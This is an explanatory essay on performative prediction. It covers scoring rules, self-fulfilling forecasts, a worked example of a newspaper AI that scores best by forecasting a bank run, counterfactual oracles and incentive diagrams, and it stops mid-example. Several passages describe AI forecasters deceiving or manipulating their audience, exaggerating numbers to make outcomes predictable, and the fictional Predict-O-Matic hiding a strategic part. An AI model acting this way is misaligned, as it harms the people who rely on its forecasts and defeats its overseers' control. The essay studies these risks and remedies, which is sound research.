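# Agents that can both act on and speak about the quantity they predict

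## The setting: one agent, two channels and one quantity

Forecasters, advisers, traders and recommendation systems make statements about quantities that matter to other people, such as whether a bank will fail, what a share will cost next week or how much a viewer will like a film. Often the same agent can also change the quantity. A share analyst may own the share. A film service that predicts a viewer's rating also picks the film, and may show the viewer its prediction first. When the agent's pay, or its reward in training, depends on the quantity or on how well the agent predicted it, the agent can gain by deceiving its audience or by making claims that come true because people heard them. Scholars have worked on parts of this problem since the mid-twentieth century, under headings such as scoring rules, self-fulfilling prophecy and, more recently, performative prediction, the study of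 predictions that change the chance of what they predict.

The *target* is the quantity the agent predicts. It may be a price, a rating, or whether some event happens. An agent has an *action channel* if it can move the target by doing something, such as trading, sabotaging a project or choosing what a user sees. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give two examples. A market that pays people for predicting a terrorist attack may give somebody a reason to commit one, and a company's internal market on whether a product launch will succeed may reward sabotage. An agent has a *speech channel* if it can move the target by saying something. This channel always works through an audience. A statement can move a share price, for example, only if people read it and respond, so the channel is only as strong as their response.

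King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break this link into steps. Somebody treats the prediction as credible, and somebody then uses it by acting on it, passing it on or just forming an expectation. The system that the prediction is about has to respond to that use in a way that makes the prediction come true. A prediction can be credible because of evidence, but also because of the forecaster's reputation, wishful thinking or an office procedure that requires a number and allows any that is available. The response can also be a change in the measurement alone. If a program predicts a high crime rate in a district and the police send more patrols there, the officers will record more offences even if the residents behave exactly as before. An agent whose reward depends on the recorded figure gains as much from this as from a real change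 in crime.

### Scoring rules and what they assume

A *scoring rule* is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happened. A poorly chosen rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a weather forecaster publishes a chance of rain p, and earns p dollars if it rains and 1 − p dollars if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p dollars. This increases with p, so the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting 100%.

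A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses this standard definition. The best-known example is squared error, also called *Brier loss* after a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. The loss is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the same forecaster again believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Reporting 70% gives a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, or 0.21 on average. Reporting 100% gives a loss of 0 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, or 0.30 on average, so the honest report now does better.

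The reason becomes visible when one writes out the expected loss for an event whose true chance is q:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and equals 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. The case for proper scoring rules assumes that the forecaster cannot influence q. Under that assumption, the uncertainty term is fixed, and the forecaster can do better only by bringing p closer to q.

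The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the first to work on such rules, put the condition in writing in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote his assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", the principal being whoever pays for the forecast. His example made this easy to grant. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had asked how to pay a weatherman so that the man would reveal his actual probabilities, and nobody suspects a weatherman of making rain. (The standard definition also supposes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) asks which rules keep a forecaster truthful who dislikes risk.)

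The assumption is much harder to justify for a software agent that forecasts its own work. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) studies AI agents that state, at each step, the probability that their current task will succeed. The paper defines properness relative to the history so far, meaning that the agent does best by reporting its honest probability given everything that has already happened. This guarantee covers the report but does not constrain the agent's next step, which also changes the chance of success. An agent rewarded only for accuracy would therefore do very well by making failure certain and forecasting it.

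### A worked example

Suppose an agent publishes a forecast p of some event and wants the lowest possible Brier loss. If the agent did nothing and forecast 50%, the event would have an even chance. The audience responds to the forecast, so that each ten points above 50% raise the true chance by four points, and each ten points below lower it by four. The agent can also act, and its act a shifts the chance by up to twenty points in either direction:

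q = 0.5 + 0.4(p − 0.5) + a, with a between −0.2 and 0.2

Write x for p − 0.5, the distance of the forecast from an even chance. Putting the formula for q into the expected loss and tidying up leaves

expected loss = 0.25 + 0.2x² − 2ax

If the agent can only speak, a is zero and the last term vanishes. Any forecast other than 50% then adds to the loss, so the agent truthfully forecasts 50% and loses 0.25. If it can only act, and nobody reads its forecast, it pushes the chance up to 70%, forecasts 70% and loses 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With both channels, it does best by pushing as hard as possible and forecasting 100%. The true chance is then 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the loss is 0.01 for the error plus 0.09 for the remaining uncertainty, or 0.10 in total.

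| Channels open | Act | Forecast | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | none | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Action alone, forecast unread | +0.2 | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Both, accurate forecast | +0.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.139 |
| Both, best-paying forecast | +0.2 | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

An agent that stays passive loses 0.25. Speaking alone does not reduce this loss, and acting alone reduces it by 0.04. Doing both reduces it by 0.15, nearly four times the sum of the separate reductions. The extra reduction comes from the term −2ax, which multiplies the act by the forecast. Making the event more likely makes a high forecast less wrong, and a high forecast leads the audience to push the event the same way. An event with a 90% chance is also far easier to predict than a coin toss.

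The agent can get most of this gain without a false forecast. If it pushes as hard as it can and then publishes 83.3%, the loss already falls to 0.139. With that much push, 83.3% is the only *fixed point*, meaning a forecast that is accurate once the audience has responded to it. Raising the forecast to 100% makes it ten points too high. A proper scoring rule adds 0.01 to the loss for this error, but the false forecast also makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the uncertainty term by 0.049.

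The agent could also have made the event less likely, forecasting 0% and leaving a true chance of 10%, for the same loss of 0.10. If the event is the closure of a factory, the agent receives the same reward for closing the factory as for saving it.

Speech alone is harmless in the top row, but that result depends on the even starting point. If the accurate forecast without any act were 60% instead of 50%, with the same audience, speech alone would produce a false forecast. The agent would get the highest expected score by forecasting 80% for an event whose true chance is then 68%. Exaggeration would also raise the expected score from an even start if the audience passed on more than half of every movement in the forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove under fairly mild conditions that the forecast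 with the highest expected score, which they call *performatively optimal*, is almost never accurate unless it lies at an extreme.

### Lies, self-fulfilling claims and plans

The forecast of 100% is fifty points higher than the 50% that would have held if the agent had stayed passive. Twenty of those points come true because the audience believed the forecast, another twenty come true because the agent acted to cause them, and the remaining ten are false.

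If the agent knows how the audience responds, those last ten points are a lie in the ordinary sense, because the agent says 100% while believing the chance is 90%, even after accounting for the statement's effects.

The points that the audience supplies come from a *self-fulfilling claim*, a statement that becomes true, or truer, because people heard it. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. King and Mertens don't require the belief to start out false. If a teacher hears that a pupil will do well and brings this about by setting harder exercises, the prophecy is self-fulfilling even if the pupil would have succeeded some other way. King and Mertens worry that the usual check fails for such claims, because a listener who compares the forecast with the outcome finds agreement,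 and neither people nor machines get an error signal. In their typical case nobody intends the outcome, and the predictor has mistaken something it influences for something it only observes. An agent that understands its audience doesn't make this mistake, but its forecasts also match the outcomes.

An *announced plan* comes true through the speaker's own actions. Unlike a weather forecaster, a company that says it will close a factory in March can make its statement true, even if nobody believes it. The speaker can deceive listeners by not carrying out the plan, or by presenting it as a forecast, so that they mistake the speaker's decision for a fact about the world. The agent in the example does the latter with its twenty points.

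People who write formal models of forecasting have not settled where honest influence ends and manipulation begins. Chan, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), counts every report that differs from the true probability as manipulation, but concedes that the distinction can be less clear in reality. One difficulty is that a forecast can change the probability of the event, so the "true probability" could be the one before the forecast or the one after it. Oesterheld and colleagues use the later one, and call a forecast honest if it matches what the expert believes once the forecast is out. That seems the better standard for a reader who has to decide what to do, since the earlier probability is out of date by then.

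But honesty does not always tell the agent what to say. If the audience instead passes on the forecast in full and the agent has no act available, then q = p, and every forecast from 0% to 100% is accurate as soon as the agent publishes it, so honesty rules none of them out. The Brier loss is then p(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100%, so an agent rewarded for minimising it would announce one of those two and be right. Real audiences rarely respond this fully, but a response that is steep in places can still leave several separate fixed points. The scoring rule then favours one at the extremes because extreme outcomes are easier to predict. Choosing well among the fixed points requires asking which outcome is better for the people concerned, which no measure of accuracy can show.

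Boeken and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which no forecast is accurate. A forecaster must state the chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak to a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast exceeds one half. In their stylised version, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of one half or less lets it happen. Either way the forecast is wrong, so even a careful, well-informed and sincere agent has nothing true to publish. The paper proposes forecasting the outbreak separately for each policy, with distancing and without.

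### Four rewards and what each makes of a false statement

So far, we have considered an agent rewarded for accuracy. A false statement reduces its reward by the squared error, so the statement is worth making only if it makes the target predictable enough to offset that loss.

Suppose instead that the agent holds a contract that cost 50 cents and pays one dollar if the event happens. Its expected profit in dollars is q − 0.5, so the forecast p affects profit only by changing q. If the agent can only speak, it announces 100%, which raises the true chance to 70% and makes the contract worth 20 cents more than it cost. The announcement is 30 points too high, and its expected Brier loss would be 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for an honest 50%, but Brier loss doesn't affect the bettor's profit. Acting without speaking also earns 20 cents, and using both channels earns 40. The gains add up because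 the bettor doesn't benefit from predictability itself.

An agent with a contract on the event cares which way the event goes. If it had sold the contract, it would forecast 0% and try to make the event less likely. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy gains equally from pushing the probability up or down, so adding even a one-cent stake decides which way it pushes. McCarthy found in 1956 that, to get a weatherman to spend the right amount on costly observations, the employer should in effect sell him the business that depends on the weather, together with a fair side bet. This does no harm when the target is rain, which the weatherman can't influence, but if a forecaster can influence the target, owning the business is a bet on it and gives him a reason to push it in one direction.

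Rewarding an agent for a high level of the target, such as a rating or a number of clicks, is like placing a bet on its behalf that the target will rise. The agent isn't penalised for a false statement in itself, and it gains whenever the statement pushes the level up. But it never gains from pushing the level down, whereas a trader may gain from talking a share down before buying it and up before selling it, because profit depends on the gap between the two prices.

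When the reward is other people's approval, it may not depend on the event at all. The listener judges the statement, perhaps years before anyone could check it, and a false statement is rewarded if the listener likes it or finds it convincing. People accept this kind of reward because waiting for the outcome can take too long. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) discuss a scheme in which two AI systems debate a question and the user's verdict decides which of them gets the reward. The scheme is meant for questions like how to keep the climate healthy for a century. They note that nothing guarantees that the winning answer is correct.

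All of this describes a single round. Over many rounds, a false statement can also reduce the agent's credibility, which shrinks the 0.4 in the example. How fast it shrinks depends on whether the audience can tell that the statement was false, which is difficult when announcing the forecast makes it mostly true.

### Drawing the incentives

The same paper belongs to a line of work, much of it from the AI company DeepMind, that represents such situations as *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, squares mark the agent's decisions and diamonds mark its rewards. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.

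Causal influence diagrams show an agent's possible incentives without requiring knowledge of how the agent works inside. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows that, after removing information that is useless for the decision, an agent can have a reason to want a variable changed only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the reward. This test includes variables the agent cannot influence. Under it, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, although no move it can play would do that. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires a complete chain from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. Such a chain shows that an incentive is possible, but whether one exists depends on the numbers. In the worked example with speech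 alone, the chain is complete, but the agent gains nothing by using it.

The diagram depends on the reward. Under a reward for accuracy, arrows reach the diamond from the target and directly from the forecast, and the direct arrow represents the penalty for a false forecast. Under a bet or a reward for the level, only the arrow from the target remains. Under a reward for approval, the arrow comes from the audience.

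The standard illustration is a question-answering system that predicts share prices. If it learns only from past prices, its answers cannot affect the data that determine its reward. Suppose instead that traders see each answer and trade on it before the price used to score it is recorded. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a system could predict that a share will be worth nothing in a week. If people trust the system enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system collects its full reward for an accurate answer. This can happen without ill will towards the company or a trading account, as long as the system is rewarded for accuracy and people believe its answers.

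The diagrams also suggest which link to cut. In the *counterfactual oracle*, proposed by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, a coin toss follows each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with the actual price. As Everitt and colleagues explain, the system then never has both the means to influence the price and a reason to do so. This holds only if the system can do nothing but speak. If it can also buy and sell the share, its trades still move the price in the unread rounds, where it can earn a reward. The second row of the table in the worked example shows such an agent. Nobody has seen its forecast, but it has pushed the probability of the event to 70%, and its loss is 0.21.

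## A newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run

A bank run starts when many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so enough withdrawals can cause the failure that people feared, and a published forecast can set off those withdrawals. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers consider this number when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The AI is rewarded for the accuracy of its forecast. It can influence the bank only through what it says, since it has no savings there and cannot trade the bank's shares.

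Once the newspaper has published p, the true chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

At forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets is zero and the true chance equals the forecast. These are the fixed points, and an honest AI could publish any of them. The expected Brier loss follows from the formula:

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Penalty for error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
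|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

Forecasting a 100% chance of a run gives the lowest expected loss. The true chance is then 94.6% and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for either of the accurate forecasts, 10% and 90%. An AI that minimizes expected loss will therefore announce that a run is certain, even though the bank would probably have survived if the AI had forecast 10%.

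This forecast is off by only 5.4 points, and that error causes little of the harm. These readers follow the newspaper so closely that no forecast, however dishonest, ends up more than 8.1 points from the truth. If the AI forecast a 100% chance of a run at each of a hundred such banks, about 95 would suffer one, and anyone who checked the record would see a good, slightly overconfident forecaster. They could not tell from the record that forecasts of 10% would have spared about 85 of those 95 banks.

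The AI publishes an alarming forecast because its readers are slightly easier to alarm than to reassure. A forecast of 100% leaves the true chance of a run 5.4 points below certainty, while a forecast of 0% leaves it 8.1 points above zero. The Brier loss is symmetric between a run and a quiet week, so if the readers were easier to reassure, the same AI would publish a soothing forecast.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate

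If the AI raises an accurate forecast of 90% to 91%, the true chance of a run rises to about 90.6%. The forecast is then about 0.4 points too high, which adds 0.000014 to the loss. But a run has also become easier to predict, so the uncertainty term falls from 0.0900 to 0.0850, a decrease roughly 350 times as large as the increase from the forecast's error.

A small enough exaggeration improves the expected score near almost any fixed point, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in proportion to it. Under the Brier loss, the exceptions are a fixed point at exactly 50%, where uncertainty peaks and a small shift hardly changes it, and a fixed point around which readers don't respond to small changes in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases are coincidences. If the audience's response is drawn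 at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also a fixed point, other than at the extremes, is zero. Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't help in general. For every such rule, and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 100%, they construct an audience for which that point is the only accurate forecast but another forecast scores better.

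How large is the exaggeration? Call the slope s: it is the number of points by which the true chance rises when the forecast rises by one point. For the Brier loss, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

p − f(p) = s(p − 0.5)

The error equals the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the earlier example, where the agent forecasts 80% for a true chance of 68%, the slope is 0.4 and the distance is 30 points, so the error is 12 points. If the best forecast is 0% or 100%, the error can be smaller than this but not larger. A forecast is never more than 50 points from 50%, so if the audience's response shifts the true chance by a fifth of any change in the forecast, the forecaster has an incentive to err by at most ten points. In the paper's simulations with two outcomes, the worst errors reached the limit of the slope times 50 points for slopes up to one half. They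 shrank at steeper slopes because a forecast cannot go above 100%.

A second bound limits how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the fixed point, but it holds only if the slope stays below one everywhere. In the bank example, the slope at 60% is 1.225. That steepness allows several fixed points, so the AI can publish 100% when 10% would also have come true.

A different scoring rule can shrink the error, but only by making the stakes very uneven. The size of the error depends on how fast the reward rises as the forecast grows more extreme, relative to how sharply the rule punishes a misreport. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find rules based on exponential functions that make this ratio as small as one likes. Suppose the slope never exceeds one half and the newspaper wants errors below one point. The rule then penalizes the same misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when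 the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. They note that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another, and a model trained this way may forecast badly wherever the stakes are tiny. Every rule that achieves such accuracy has this defect, which gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks.

Even a nearly honest forecaster would prefer some fixed points to others. An exponential scoring rule gives the highest score at the highest fixed point, and its mirror image gives the highest score at the lowest. In the bank example, the first version leads to a forecast near 90% and the second to one near 10%. The newspaper could choose the second, but it would then be building its own judgement that bank runs are bad into the scoring rule, which was appealing because it was supposed to reward only accuracy.

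This remedy fails with three outcomes. If the newspaper asks whether the bank will suffer a run, merge with a rival or carry on as before, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence while that influence is small. Roughly, a forecast over two outcomes can move only along a line, so steep stakes along that line are enough to keep the error small. With three outcomes, the forecast can also move sideways, where those stakes don't have this effect.

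Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes to see how large the errors typically are. They generated 1,000 random audiences, each a linear rule that turns the published probabilities into true ones, and computed the best-scoring forecast for each. They abandoned 52 runs that hadn't finished after two minutes, leaving 948. The mean error, the straight-line distance between the published probabilities and the true ones, was 0.100. That is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven points and understating another by seven. The forecasts were on average 0.152 from the fixed point. Half of the errors were below 0.076 and a quarter exceeded 0.138, so a minority of large errors raise the mean.

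These simulated worlds are highly simplified. Linear audiences have a single fixed point except in rare cases, so none of them resembles the bank, which has three. The forecaster also knows exactly how its audience responds, and those responses are randomly generated rather than taken from newspaper readers. The simulation makes the problem hard to dismiss as a curiosity, but it doesn't show how far off a real forecaster would be.

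### Fines, and scoring banks in pairs

If the pay itself tempts the forecaster to exaggerate, the newspaper could add a punishment. Chan studies this in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, where an audit may catch a misreport and the expected fine grows with its size. In Chan's "drift" model, the true chance moves part of the way from its starting value q towards the forecast. With the Brier score, and an expected fine of k/2 times the squared misreport, the best-paying forecast differs from q by

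s(2q − 1) / (k + 2 − 4s)

unless this would take the forecast past 0% or 100%. For q = 60% and s = 0.4, the misreport without a fine is 20 points. An expected fine equal to the squared misreport (k = 2) reduces it to 3.3 points, and one ten times heavier reduces it to 0.4. No finite fine brings it to zero. For a tiny lie the fine, like the Brier penalty, is proportional to the square, and the gain is still proportional to the lie.

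Chan also considers a "reversion" model, in which a confident forecast makes the event less certain. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay at home because they expect to win. The highest-scoring forecasts are then too cautious. A newspaper that doesn't know which kind of audience it has can't correct the error, because it doesn't know the error's direction.

Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule, paying the expert a flat fee and relying on the audit alone to deter misreporting. The expert then does best by being honest, since misreporting can only lose them money. A human expert would in effect earn a salary and face a penalty for lying, and a court can demand the documents that show what a financial firm believed. Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Chan also assumes that larger departures from the true chance are easier to detect, but an auditor who can measure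 that departure has little need for the forecast.

A more promising idea comes from Boeken and colleagues, who prove that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees accurate forecasts in general once forecasts can influence outcomes. They propose to remove the uncertainty term from the loss, so that the forecaster pays for error alone and gains nothing from a predictable world. This requires an estimate of the true chance, which a single outcome cannot supply, but two outcomes under the same forecast can. For two banks with outcomes y₁ and y₂, each equal to 1 if there is a run and 0 if there is none, their estimate comes down to the penalty

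(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

If the two outcomes are independent and have the same true chance q, this penalty averages exactly (p − q)². In the bank example, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero, and the forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.003. The AI no longer has a reason to exaggerate or to prefer a run.

The AI no longer has a reason to avoid a run either, since the three accurate forecasts tie. The method needs two similar banks whose depositors read the same forecast and act independently of one another. That independence is unlikely in a bank run, because a run on one bank frightens the depositors of the next. The method is better suited to forecasts made repeatedly for separate cases, such as the chance that a patient misses an appointment.

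### Would a trained model use its influence?

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows how readers respond and picks the number with the best expected score. It isn't obvious that training produces such a forecaster.

Suppose the newspaper trains its model by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The model publishes a forecast, and the bank either suffers a run or doesn't. The update then depends on how a slightly different forecast would have scored *given the same outcome*, ignoring the possibility that a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson concluded in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this kind of training moves the model towards accurate forecasts rather than the best-scoring ones. When the model forecasts a 100% chance of a run,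 no run happens in 5.4% of cases, and on average the updates lower its forecast. The updates balance out only where the forecast matches the true chance of a run.

The model's starting forecast determines which accurate forecast it reaches. At a forecast of 50%, the true chance is 47.6%, so the updates push the forecast down until it reaches 10%. At 70%, the true chance is 71.8%, so the forecast climbs to 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable, since a small deviation in either direction grows. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as safer than deliberate optimisation, because nothing selects the fixed point for a purpose. That seems right, though the bank could still fail because of the model's starting values.

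The conclusion also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning can try out forecasts and strengthen the ones that score well, and the score reflects the forecast's effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this training, when done on live questions, again leads to the best-scoring forecast, which is 100% in the example. Two newspapers could therefore use the same scoring rule and data source but different training methods, and only one would end up with a model that causes runs to improve its score.

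*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model could come to optimise its own influence even though nobody trained it to. The first is search. A model may compare several candidate forecasts by their expected scores and publish the winner, because engineers designed it to or because it learned to in training. The second is selection between models. If the newspaper runs several models and keeps the one with the best record, a model that forecasts 100% will tend to beat an equally well-informed one that forecasts 90%. Competition between companies works in the same way. The third is generalisation from historical data. When a model learns from past events, its answers cannot change them, so the most accurate forecast always scores best. This stops being true only after deployment, when people read the forecasts and the model knows it. The fourth is that developers may build powerful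 models by some process other than gradient updates, in which case the reassuring argument about gradient updates doesn't apply.

The historical route looks hardest to rule out. It requires no mistake in training, and testing the model on more past questions cannot reveal it, because both kinds of model answer those questions identically. The post *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* suggests that pre-training include practice cases in which forecasts do influence somebody, such as a simple simulated decision maker. It says the model might learn restraint only in those scenarios, but describes this as a somewhat unnatural way to generalise.

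The question matters beyond newspapers because some researchers hope to use powerful language models purely as predictors. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that prediction is a simple goal and so among the easier ones to instil reliably. For example, they would ask a model what a research project will have produced a year from now, and use the answer. They assume that a pure predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier, so it would not take over the world's computers to improve its forecasts.

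Myopia in that sense doesn't settle the bank case, however. The AI there makes one forecast about one event, with no later outputs to prepare for, and 100% still has the best expected score. "The best prediction possible" could mean the most accurate forecast or the one with the lowest loss, and these differ as soon as anybody reacts to the forecast. A safe predictor would also have to treat the outcome as fixed when it chooses its answer. Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that a language model will be the right kind of predictor. They list an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy among the things a language model might be, and they warn that a model known only to have been trained on prediction could behave arbitrarily in new situations.

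The best-known illustration of what could go wrong is a short story, *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting system that people set up to be accurate and that ends up interfering with the world. In the passages that *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes, a character worries that permanent tyranny would suit the system well, as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Later the system turns out to contain a part that thinks strategically. As in Hudson's search route, the learning algorithm keeps this part because it is useful, even though it sometimes distorts the forecasts for its own ends.

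The real cases in that article are less dramatic. In the summer of 2014, one forecast put Ebola cases at 1.4 million by early 2015 without further intervention. The eventual number was far lower, perhaps partly because the forecast alarmed governments into acting. Such cases show that audiences respond to forecasts, sometimes strongly, but not that a forecaster chose its number to get that response. Hudson, who proposes scoring several predictors against one another so that none gains from a more predictable world, tested the idea in a toy environment. Boeken and colleagues tested their estimates on synthetic data. The arithmetic behind the incentive is sound, but neither experiment can show whether a language model forecasting for real readers would act on it.

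An AI can also have an audience that is not human. *Predictors as Agents* describes a system in which one component makes predictions and another uses them to choose actions. The predictor could then steer the system towards fixed points that are easy to predict, even if they serve the system's objective badly. In the discussion of *Predictors as Agents*, one side argued that training would favour predictors that find fixed points with good scores. The other side described a procedure that finds fixed points without looking for a good score. It simulates about a million possible worlds, moves the forecasts 1% of the way towards what would have been correct, and repeats. Both sides may be right, because the reply describes one way of finding fixed points, while the original claim is about which ways training would favour.

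### Forecasts that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads, so using it doesn't require knowing how the model thinks. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) works out the details and calls the hiding of an answer an *erasure*. Even when erasures are rare, the AI does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

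They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In some rounds nobody read the forecasts, and each company earned a fixed profit. In the public rounds, investors read the forecasts, and each company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the profit the network had predicted. The network learned only from the unread rounds, and its error fell to zero there but not in the public rounds. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network predicted 6, but investors' enthusiasm after reading the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The only accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since publishing that number would have led to a profit of 10.5.

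So the remedy makes forecasts less accurate in the rounds that people care about. How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose the bank's chance of a run would be 20% if the newspaper printed nothing. The AI then says 20%, publication lowers the true chance to 15.8%, and the printed forecast is 4.2 points too high. That is a modest error to accept in exchange for an AI that no longer gains from a run. For a warning, the inaccuracy can even be welcome because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, someone who asks about future dangers wants predictions that help stop themselves from coming true.

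The practical drawbacks are more serious. The model learns only from erased rounds, so the newspaper has to withhold some of its forecasts and wait to see what happens. Each question must also have an answer that a machine can check. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to carry out the treatment in the erased rounds too, without having seen the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing forecasts by erasing them only in a "planning world", a model of reality that the system uses to work out its answer. The guarantee then depends on how well the planning world represents a world without the forecast.

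Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider a simpler restriction, an AI that may choose only from a short list of safe answers. This can stop an AI from talking its way out of human control, but it would not protect the bank, because a "yes" can start a run. They say the worst questions for such a system are those where answering makes an unlikely event likely.

Secrecy may be the hardest condition to keep. After an erasure, nobody must be allowed to ask a second AI the same question. If the first AI expects someone to ask, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second AI's answer, which brings back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. A newspaper can enforce this rule in its own office but not at its competitors, where depositors can look for a forecast if the first newspaper prints none. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still counts the influence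 of predictions on outcomes among the fundamental problems of AI oracles, and adds that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist.

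## An adviser whose forecasts decide what is done

Unlike the newspaper, whose readers could respond to its forecast however they liked, many forecasters advise a single client. The client has a few options, asks what each would lead to, and picks the one that looks best. For example, a company might choose between two products based on sales forecasts. The adviser has no action channel, and its speech channel works only through the client's decision.

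A hospital example from Hudson shows why the client should ask about each option separately. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As with the Covid-19 outbreak, no single forecast can be right, because any forecast over 70% lowers the chance to 20% by triggering the care, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the care, so nine in ten of these patients die. Its expected Brier loss is 0.13, against 0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold.

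If the unit asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, the pair "20% with, 90% without" is correct whatever the staff then do. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures separately for several pollution scenarios.

### When separate forecasts can be correct

Boeken and colleagues work out when this move succeeds. Once the option is fixed, the outcome must no longer depend on the forecast, a property they call *forecast-invariance*. It holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the option taken and no hidden factor influences both the choice and the outcome. Suppose a grim forecast also leads nurses to check on a patient less often. The forecast then affects the patient in a way that doesn't depend on the decision about extra care, so the forecast for "with extra care" again changes the outcome it describes. They prove that if one knows only which variables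 affect which, and some path from forecast to outcome avoids the options, at least one world fitting that knowledge has no correct forecast. They also concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

When options are vague, a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without settling what they would order there. By predicting a disappointing meal, the forecaster can push the diner towards a cheap dish. Listing every dish as a separate option prevents this but makes the list very long. Hudson shows that, under the two-adviser scoring described below, the client can split the list in half, ask what choosing from each half would lead to, drop the worse half and repeat. A thousand options take about ten comparisons.

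### A lie that nobody tests

Othman and Sandholm pointed out in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that asking about each option separately creates a new opportunity for manipulation. In their example, option 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.25. The client wants success and takes the option with the higher forecast. The adviser earns the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This rule is strictly proper, like the Brier loss, but higher scores are better and the maximum is zero.

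An honest adviser reports 0.5 and 0.25, the client takes option 1, and the adviser expects

ln 0.5 = −0.693

Suppose the adviser reports 0.2 for option 1 and tells the truth about option 2. The client now takes option 2, and the adviser expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

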